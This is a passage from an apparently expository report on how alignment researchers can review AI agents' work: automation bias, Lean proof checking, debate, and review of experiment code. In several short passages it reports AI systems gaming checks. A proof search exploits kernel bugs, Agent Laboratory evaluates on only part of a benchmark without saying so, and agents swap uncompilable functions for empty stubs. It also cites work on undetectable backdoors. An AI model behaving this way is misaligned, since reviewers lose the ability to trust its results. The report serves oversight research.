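People also reject advice they should take. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer 36% of the time. They missed 61 correct answers this way and lost 17 by following wrong advice. The AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so physicians had more chances to go wrong by rejecting its advice than by following it.

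*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured how often physicians trusted wrong outputs and distrusted right ones from a reasoning model that could not use tools. Of the roughly 245 outputs they trusted, 27% were wrong. Of the roughly 70 they distrusted, 53% were right. Their distrust was still informative, because the outputs they trusted were right more often, 73% of the time. An agent that used tools, and so gave physicians steps to verify, reduced the two errors combined.

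Researchers sometimes lose trust in AI output for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked with AI tools. Seven lost confidence because the output seemed generic or shallow, which made it hard to decide how far to trust even factually accurate output. Reviewers can underrate correct results because the writing is bland, as well as overrate wrong ones because it is fluent.

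### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

Adding a human reviewer to an AI system does not guarantee a better result than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. By that comparison, the combination did worse at making decisions but better at creating content. It also did better when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse when the AI was better.

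The same reviewer can improve a weaker AI's results and worsen a stronger one's. Suppose she overrules 60% of an AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones on yes-or-no questions, where overruling a wrong answer always gives the right one. If the AI alone gets 60 of 100 questions right, she corrects 24 answers and spoils six, which raises the score to 78. If it gets 90 right, she corrects six and spoils nine, which lowers the score to 87.

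The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most work with modern language models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the average loss disappears when the analysis covers only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Trials with newer models still show little gain over the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of physicians using language models. Two of them found that assistance improved diagnosis or patient management, and also compared the assisted physicians with the AI alone. The assisted physicians did not clearly beat the AI in either trial.

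Recchia and colleagues found the same with non-experts. They gave 192 people difficult questions in law, medicine and an invented language, and told them the AI was right most of the time. After questioning the AI for several minutes, participants got 71% right, up from about 56%. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting every answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Some of that success probably came from people using their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the AI when they did not. This strategy works while people know things that the model does not, but as models improve, people end up simply deferring.

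In alignment research, a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if the errors she catches are the dangerous ones, or if she is the only safeguard against a system that nobody has yet shown to be trustworthy. But a team should not assume that human sign-off makes results more accurate, especially on tasks where the agent outperforms its reviewers.

### Which remedies help

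Explanations mostly make people agree with the AI more. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues cite a similar result in radiology, where heatmaps showing what the AI had looked at made radiologists defer faster to its diagnoses, whether right or wrong. As Fok and Weld argued, an explanation helps when it lets the reader check the answer. Otherwise it takes time to read and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

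**Displayed confidence** can help if the system is less confident when it is wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested a medical search tool that expressed doubt in the first person. People agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. But doubt attached to correct answers will make people reject some of them. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* suggests that a precise figure such as "AI content: 87%" can anchor a teacher's judgement before she has examined the essay in detail. A confidence score on an agent's report could do the same, so it is worth showing only after someone has compared the agent's past scores with how often it was right.

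**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer** makes people think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of forcing people to reflect, such as making them wait for the answer. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't fully protect reviewers. Chanda's physicians had all committed to an answer first, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Deciding first also takes much more effort in research, where it could mean repeating a week's work. A quicker version is for the researcher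 to write down, before opening an agent's chart, what result she expects and what would make her doubt it.

**Showing evidence** had the most striking mixed effect. Physicians in Chanda's study adopted correct advice 77% of the time when they thought at least one cited passage supported the AI's answer, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when they thought a passage supported it, compared with 92% when they thought none did. They did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease but didn't show that the diagnosis was correct.

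It was reasonable to rely on the passages, since the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question saw support, compared with 66% when they did not. But the remaining errors then came with passages that seemed to prove them. The physicians judged the support themselves after seeing the AI's answer, so the study cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of already being inclined to agree. Nobody tested showing the evidence without the AI's answer. An agent could do this by giving a researcher the result files and letting her draw the conclusion. That would remove an answer she might otherwise follow, but it would take more of her time.

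Looking for more evidence does not necessarily correct a wrong first impression. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. Showing arguments for both sides worked better. In their first study, people who read the AI's case for each answer moved less towards the AI's preferred answer and were more accurate when the AI was wrong. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and their probability estimates were worse than those of people who had not seen the arguments.

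**Training, warnings and second reviewers** have a mixed record. *Check the box!* describes flight-simulator studies in which making people responsible for their accuracy reduced automation bias, as did telling them about the bias and urging them to verify. Pairs of crew members were as prone to the bias as individuals. In electronic prescribing, training about the bias and prompts to verify have had little success. In the controlled trials collected in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, training barely improved scientific reviewers' ability to find planted errors.

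### What carries over to alignment research

The largest difference between these experiments and research is time. Recchia's participants spent about seven minutes on each question, and Chanda's physicians answered 16 questions in under half an hour. A researcher can spend a day rerunning an experiment with different random seeds, which gives her new data instead of another opinion about the old data. The error rates in these studies are therefore a poor guide to what she would miss if she used that day well. They are a better guide to the many smaller judgements she makes between such checks, such as whether to open a log file or accept a summary.

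The share of wrong advice is also unrealistically high. Advice was wrong in 30% of cases in the main part of the mammogram study and in half of the cases in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan, because studying rare errors would take many more participants. A good agent errs less often on routine tasks, so reviewers would see fewer errors, but the research on reliable aids suggests that they would miss a larger share of them.

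Every experiment here that counted wrong decisions had an answer key. Fuzzy tasks may not have one, and Jones's participants did not learn to distrust an assistant that was always wrong unless someone told them the right answers.

Planting known errors in an agent's work can give reviewers some feedback. Feedback worked within a few trials for Jones's students, who learned the right answer immediately after each decision. In the prescribing research, however, exposing people to an aid's failures was among the remedies that had little success. A team that plants errors can therefore count on learning how often its reviewers miss them, but not on making the reviewers more vigilant, and it should measure any improvement separately.

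## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof if it is written in a language made for this. The check doesn't depend on whether a reviewer is tired or trusts the agent too much. She still has to judge what the proof establishes, and the AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 show how much work that can take.

### How a proof assistant works

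A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both used a proof assistant called Lean for the formal proofs they released in autumn 2026. Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

The user writes a formal statement, such as "no rational number has a square equal to 2", in which every term has an exact definition. She or an AI agent then writes the proof. The proof for this example assumes that such a number exists, writes it as a fraction *a*/*b* in lowest terms, and shows that *a* and *b* must both be even, which contradicts "lowest terms". Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Even a step that a paper would cover with the word "clearly" needs a full justification.

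Because Lean's kernel makes the final check, it doesn't matter how the agent found the proof, even if it guessed. But the agent may have left a gap, which Lean lets an author mark with the keyword "sorry" while working on the rest, so a finished proof must contain no "sorry".

The kernel can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the code exploited a missing check in the kernel, which made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

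The false proof had also passed nanoda, a kernel written independently by a different programmer. Nanoda did have the missing check, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that the proof also exploited. Two kernels written separately will rarely have matching bugs by chance, but a strong model that keeps searching for a proof both accept may find a pair of bugs that one proof can exploit. A third kernel, lean4lean, offered no extra protection because its author had ported the faulty part from the official one.

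Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, and it has a proof of consistency. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but the compiler that turns it into a running program could still have bugs. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against compiler bugs.

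### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

If several up-to-date kernels accept a proof, a researcher can be almost certain that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but much less certain that it means what the paper claims in words.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a deliberately misleading example from Goldbach's conjecture, the still unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the even number, the formal version requires their sum minus the even number to equal zero. Lean's whole numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore meet the requirement for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because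 the formal statement is true, but that statement is not Goldbach's conjecture.

Even when such mistakes are rare, they can affect a large share of accepted proofs, because a misstated claim is often much easier to prove than the real one. Suppose an agent tries to prove 1,000 hard claims and misstates 50 of them in a way that makes them trivial. If it proves all 50 and 10% of the other 950, Lean accepts 145 proofs. About 34% of those don't prove the intended claim, although the agent misstated only 5% of the claims it attempted. Checking the proofs with more kernels won't reduce that 34%.

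In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Its model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to reading such claims, warns that AI-generated code needs some tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

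One thing to check is which axioms a proof uses. An axiom is an assumption that the kernel takes as given, so an agent that added its own claim as an axiom could prove it in one line. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and most ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones, so a hidden axiom is easy to find. Assumptions in the theorem's statement are harder to judge, because nearly every theorem has some and the list of axioms doesn't include them.

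### A theorem about no agent at all

Suppose a researcher asks for conditions under which an AI agent is safe, and gets back a Lean proof that an agent never harms anyone if it both stops as soon as its operator sends a shutdown command and always finishes its task. The task takes five steps, and the operator can send the command at any time.

If the operator sends the stop command after step three, an agent that stops leaves the task unfinished, and an agent that finishes the task ignores the command, so no agent can meet both conditions. The theorem is still true, but only because no agent meets its conditions, so it provides no information about any agent. The opposite conclusion, that every such agent does harm someone, also follows from the same conditions.

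The kernel accepts a proof if its logic is valid, even when no agent can meet the theorem's conditions. The researcher can catch this problem by asking for a particular agent and a proof that it meets the conditions. She can also ask the AI to prove the opposite conclusion from the same conditions. If it succeeds, the conditions contradict each other.

An example that meets the theorem's conditions may still be useless. Suppose the second condition becomes "never starts anything that the operator might need to interrupt". An agent that does nothing meets both conditions, so the theorem now applies to something, but the researcher wasn't worried about idle agents. The example needs to resemble the system she wants to deploy. She should also read the definition of "harm". If it covers only deleting files, an agent that emails them to a stranger can still count as harmless.

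### How experts came to accept the results of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis had the easiest statement to check. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It came with a four-page note and no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Nobody could have read all 17 million lines in a day, or probably in a year.

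The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria. The formal statement must be right, the code must compile, it must prove that statement and not a similar one, and several checkers must accept the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before this proof existed. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

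Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own checks within hours. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. The last check matters because an altered library could change what "zeta function" means in the statement.

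Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so a Claude model helped to check a proof that Claude had helped to find. The model was running fixed programs, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof file. Using Claude for the check would have been a serious weakness if the model had been giving an opinion instead.

Most people who believe the result will still be relying on others. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority because he has not convinced himself by studying them. The appeal is fairly safe because a doubter can rerun the checks, and the statement she has to read is short even though the proof is enormous. But the checks only show that the hypothesis is true. In *The stochastic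 parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Trying every assignment takes 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, along with a Lean proof.

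Two days later, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then Anthropic had also released a refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had written simpler proofs, with weaker bounds, to make the idea easier to follow. A proof that an expert can read in an afternoon is a useful second check, because the expert would notice a misstated theorem that the kernel would accept. OpenAI also arranged for three complexity theorists to verify and study its proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999. In the listing for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the label for how well people understand the paper is "some parts".

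The theorem proved in Lean has a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result and that its bound is still good enough to refute the hypothesis. Anyone who needs the paper's exact bound has to rely on the prose proof.

Szeider also worked out how large the input must be before the algorithm beats trying every assignment. For the version with the best bound, it must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. So the result matters a great deal to theory but has no direct use on any computer. Many theorems had the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this other problem is hard". Their proofs are still valid, but they no longer give a reason to think the other problem is hard, though Fortnow points out that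 it may be hard anyway.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials, but it is of interest because it implies that, on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary one. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system on the problem using an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof during the third day and that Lean accepted it. Four theorists who had proved a special case in August then read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter exposition.

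Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it. The certificate rules out a bad step in a long argument, and the experts would notice if the theorem were not the intended one.

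People still misread the result. One computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the proof had ended hopes of quantum supremacy, the idea that quantum computers can do what ordinary ones can't. The proof doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Shor's method for factoring numbers, because that method exploits a repeating pattern that random inputs almost never have. A theorem about the safety of AI systems would be at least as easy to overstate, and fewer readers would know enough to object.

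### Proofs that few people understand

Many of the AI-written papers are hard even for specialists to follow. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. Moshkovitz found this one nearly unreadable without AI help and its citations often irrelevant.

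About three weeks later, she gave two talks on the main ideas. According to Aaronson's October 2026 posts, headed *Podcast about the Topic*, she had studied the proof with the conjecture's author, other colleagues and the model GPT-6 Astra. Using an AI system to explain an AI proof is less risky when a machine has checked the proof, because the theorem's truth doesn't depend on the explanation. A wrong explanation could still confuse her about why the theorem is true.

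People can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his advisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none to offer.

An alignment team could test its own researchers in a similar way. Before relying on a theorem that an agent has proved, the team could ask the researcher presenting it which assumption the result depends on most and what would go wrong without that assumption. A researcher who can't answer is also unlikely to notice that no agent meets the theorem's conditions.

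### Proofs written only in prose

Most proofs, whether by people or AI, are written only in prose. A reader has to find any errors, so the miss rates discussed earlier apply.

AI systems used to write very poor proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues had experts grade models' full written solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. One model earned about a quarter of the points and the others less than 5%. Those systems are long out of date. By 12 November 2026, OpenAI had retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code in its October release, just under 1%, because of a sign error. The two sets of results aren't comparable, since the first gives the share of points earned on set problems and the second gives the share of papers retracted among those OpenAI chose to release.

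The true error rate in the release could be well above 1%. The retractions cover only the errors that people found in five weeks, in papers that specialists struggled to read.

Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. This is weaker evidence for Lean than it sounds, because if a single mistake caused all three of OpenAI's retractions, that mistake had about a 55% chance of falling among the papers without Lean code even if Lean made no difference. The better reason to trust the certified papers is that Lean's kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step, such as one containing a sign error.

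Human proofs fail in the same ways. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson discussed in his blog post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. Keller and Klein retracted the proof after another mathematician found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. Journals miss errors too. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) argue that a published "proof" that P is not equal to NP, a famous open conjecture in computer science, falls far short because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

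A team that cannot formalise a whole paper can still ask an agent to formalise the lemma it trusts least. If the agent succeeds and the formal statement matches the lemma, the team can rely on that lemma. If the agent fails, the lemma may be false or just hard to formalise, so it deserves a closer look.

Lean code for a theorem doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts its output, so it can replace a faulty argument with a different one that works. They argue that this kind of mismatch occurred in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities in ordinary language is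 harder than any computational problem. Experts can still check a single short statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

If the formal statement is right, a machine-checked theorem is true whatever the written proof contains. But differences between the written and formal proofs matter to a reader who wants to reuse the argument. An alignment researcher might apply a step from the written proof to a different training method without knowing that the proof checker never checked that step.

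### What proof can do for alignment theory

Alignment has few theorems to build on. Aaronson, who taught a course on alignment theory in autumn 2026, says the field has no textbook and no canonical core of nontrivial theorems. His reading list does include mathematical work, some of it about debate. Debate is a proposed method of review in which two AI systems argue before a judge.

A simple case shows what one can prove about debate. Two debaters disagree about the result of a million-step calculation, and the judge has time to check only one step. Each debater writes down the state of the calculation after every step. They agree at the start and disagree at the end, so the judge compares their records at the midpoint. If the records agree there, she searches the second half, and otherwise the first. She repeats this, and after about 20 halvings she is left with one step where the debaters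 agree on the input and disagree on the output. She does that step herself and sees who is wrong. A debater whose record is correct therefore always wins.

Researchers have proved much more general results. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) shows that debate with optimal play could let a judge settle far harder questions than she could alone. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more.

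An agent could probably formalise the million-step example in Lean quickly. But the theorem assumes a question with definite steps, a debater that gets all of them right, and a judge who never errs on the disputed step. Two models with similar training may make the same mistake and agree, leaving the judge nothing to examine. Suppose this happens on 5% of questions, one debater is fully correct on the rest, and the judge gets the disputed step right 90% of the time. Debate then gives the right answer on 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86% of questions, compared with 100% under the theorem's assumptions. A question such as whether a model's answers are honest may have no agreed list of steps.

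Other results have a similar gap. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, also on Aaronson's list, proves that in certain environments the best strategies for most goals keep many options open. Training doesn't generally produce the best strategy for any goal, so the theorem is a reason to look for power-seeking in a trained model but doesn't show that it is there.

Impossibility theorems can be easier to use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, shows that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A team that got its model from someone it doesn't trust therefore can't rely on testing alone to rule out a backdoor. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, and an assumption can stop being standard, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October.

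Proof works best on the ordinary software around a model. "Never accepts a contradiction" has an exact meaning for con-leche because it is a program with known rules. Similarly, a team could prove that a filter never lets an agent write outside a given folder. The team could not yet prove that the agent is honest, because nobody has defined honesty exactly enough to state what would be proved.

A theorem can at least show what to measure in a trained model. In the debate example, this is how often both debaters make the same mistake and how often the judge gets the last step wrong, and an experiment can estimate both rates.

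## Reviewing the code behind an experiment

To estimate how often two AI debaters make the same mistake, a team needs code that runs the debates and counts the errors. A bug in that code can make the estimate wrong even though the program runs normally.

### Why research bugs stay hidden

A bug in an experiment is often harder to notice than a bug in a product. If an online shop charges the wrong amount, customers complain. A bug in an experiment usually just changes a number, and the researcher ran the experiment because she didn't know what that number would be. If the code outputs 76% when the true figure is 70%, the result won't look wrong to her.

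*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes several bugs of this kind that AI reviewers found and human reviewers had not raised. Code with such bugs runs without an error message. In one model of a disease outbreak, a variable meant to track new infections was counting recoveries. Recoveries rise and fall a little later than infections, so the curve would still have looked like an outbreak. Another analysis assumed 365 data points a year, but its data covered only trading days, about 252 a year.

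### How three faults create a false finding

Suppose an agent tests whether a new training method makes a chatbot less likely to drop a correct answer when the user objects. It takes 500 questions that both the ordinary chatbot and the retrained one answer correctly, and objects to every answer. On questions that were not used in the retraining, both chatbots keep 70% of their answers. A correct experiment would report that each kept 350 of its 500 answers.

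Test data may have leaked into training. If 100 of the 500 test questions were also in the training data, the retrained chatbot may have learned to keep its answer on all of them. If it keeps its answer on 70% of the other 400, the same rate as before retraining, it scores 380 out of 500, or 76%, and the method appears to add six points.

The baseline may be wrong. Suppose the agent ran the ordinary chatbot with a shorter limit on reply length. The limit cuts off 50 replies, and the scoring code counts them all as dropped answers, although the chatbot would have kept 35 of them. The ordinary chatbot scores 315 out of 500, or 63%, and the retrained one appears seven points better.

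The code may also compute the score on the wrong subset of replies. Suppose the retrained chatbot drops its answer in 50 replies too vague for the scoring code to classify. If the code skips those replies, it reports 350 out of 450, or 78%, which looks like a gain of eight points.

Any of these gains would pass a standard significance test. Asking more questions would not help, because a larger sample reduces random noise but leaves the fault in place. A reviewer can find all three faults quickly by counting how many test questions appear in the training data, and checking whether both chatbots ran with the same settings and whether both percentages are out of 500.

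AI systems do make such mistakes. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a system called Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on only part of the benchmark it was given. In another case, the evaluation used newly generated data. The papers the systems wrote mentioned neither fact. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), which summarises this work, adds that finding the problems required the logs and code as well as the finished paper.

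### How often AI-written code falls short

Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, where a problem counts as solved if the agent's fix passes a set of automated tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, without telling them which fixes came from an AI. METR estimated that roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human fixes that the projects had actually merged.

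Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Poor style matters in software that people will maintain for years, but it doesn't make an experiment's result wrong, so the share of test-passing code that would give a wrong number is probably well below half. The agents also had only one attempt, with no feedback, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

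However, the fixes were small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison of 18 tasks. Code for a new experiment is often closer to 500 lines than to 17, and it rarely comes with tests that somebody else wrote.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests written for one fix can be too strict for a different fix that also works. METR checked 27 problems for this and found it in one.

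AI-written code often lacks checks for unusual input. In the chatbot experiment, for example, code that doesn't check for empty replies might count each one as a dropped answer. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* cites a 2025 study by Tambon and colleagues, which found that 35% of AI-generated code was less robust than human code and that missing checks caused over 90% of the deficiencies. The models in that study are out of date, so the 35% figure is a poor estimate for current agents.

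Defects do more damage when an agent keeps building on them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that agents base later work on mistakes they have not noticed. Telling the agent that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, while starting over without that information did not. Agent code that had passed verification was nearly as good to build on as human code. A researcher should therefore check the code that loads and splits the data before an agent runs fifty experiments with it.

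### Too much code to read

Agents write code faster than people can read it. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project in which three engineers directed agents that produced about a million lines in five months. They merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), or 3.5 per engineer per day, which is about 2,300 lines. Reading those lines at five seconds each would take each engineer more than three hours a day.

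Selective reading works better for experiment code than for most product code, because a small part of it usually determines the result. A researcher with half an hour should read the lines that choose the data, set up the baseline and compute the score. She can skip most of the code that draws charts or saves files, since a mistake there is easier to notice or does not affect the result.

### What AI code reviewers catch

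A second AI system can read the rest. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University collected 1,800 code changes that had each introduced a bug that people later found and fixed. They gave each change to AI reviewers and counted how often the bug was among a reviewer's top five findings. On the 1,000 changes from open-source projects, the best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%. Each Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars.

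Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards. The second figure is more relevant to a researcher who has already read the code herself, because it covers bugs that human reviewers had missed.

Several conditions that made bugs harder to find are common in research code. Reviewers were worse at detecting bugs in large changes and bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. In two private repositories at a large company, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, performance fell by up to 25.5%. A leak of test data is often not visible in the changed lines either, because one file may build the training set and another the test set. An AI reviewer could find the overlap by running the code, but Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps.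 Some reviewers also made mistakes because they trusted a misleading comment or description.

Yang and colleagues' test can include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so the detection rate could be lower for bugs that changed a number without anyone ever discovering them.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models and found lower rates. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of 174 known bugs. This is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 36.4% in Yang and colleagues' test on bugs discovered after merging, so newer models may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the product by how useful its comments were would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

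A researcher can use the earlier formula for a passed check to turn these detection rates into a level of confidence in a script. Suppose 60% of an agent's analysis scripts are sound and the rest have one serious bug each. The researcher investigates everything an AI reviewer reports about one script and finds no real bug. If the reviewer catches 64% of bugs, she can be 81% confident that the script is sound. If it catches a third, she can be 69% confident, and if it catches 8%, only 62%.

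False alarms are harder to measure, because a comment about something other than the known bug may still be correct. The nearest available figure is that about 22% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were not useful. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, found that reviewers designed to find every hidden issue also produced many spurious findings. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at telling which of its findings are real. Its example is curl, a widely used data transfer tool whose developers had fixed more than 100 issues found by AI tools. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

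In Yang and colleagues' test, a reviewer scores well if it names the known bug and loses nothing for other findings that are wrong. This helps to reconcile their results with *Built on Broken Assumptions*, which found that agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. Someone who wants to judge whether code is sound needs to know how often a reviewer catches real bugs and how often it reports false ones.

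AI reviews don't necessarily make human reviewers better at finding serious bugs. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which AI-generated reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. The AI's comments redirected the experts' attention, which resembles the automation bias discussed earlier. A researcher can reduce this risk by reading the lines that determine the result before she opens the AI's review.

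Better instructions can improve an AI reviewer cheaply. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, prompts that encouraged more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

### When tests can replace most of the reading

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the Claude agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. He read a lot of the new code but could not read every line in that time.

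Sumner could rely on Bun's existing tests instead. They were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and they made more than a million individual checks. He merged the new version after every test had passed on every platform. He also confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not deleted or skipped any. For each change, two other instances of Claude looked for bugs. They saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

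Both the tests and the reviewers were necessary. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. The reviewers also caught memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. Such errors can cause crashes and security flaws.

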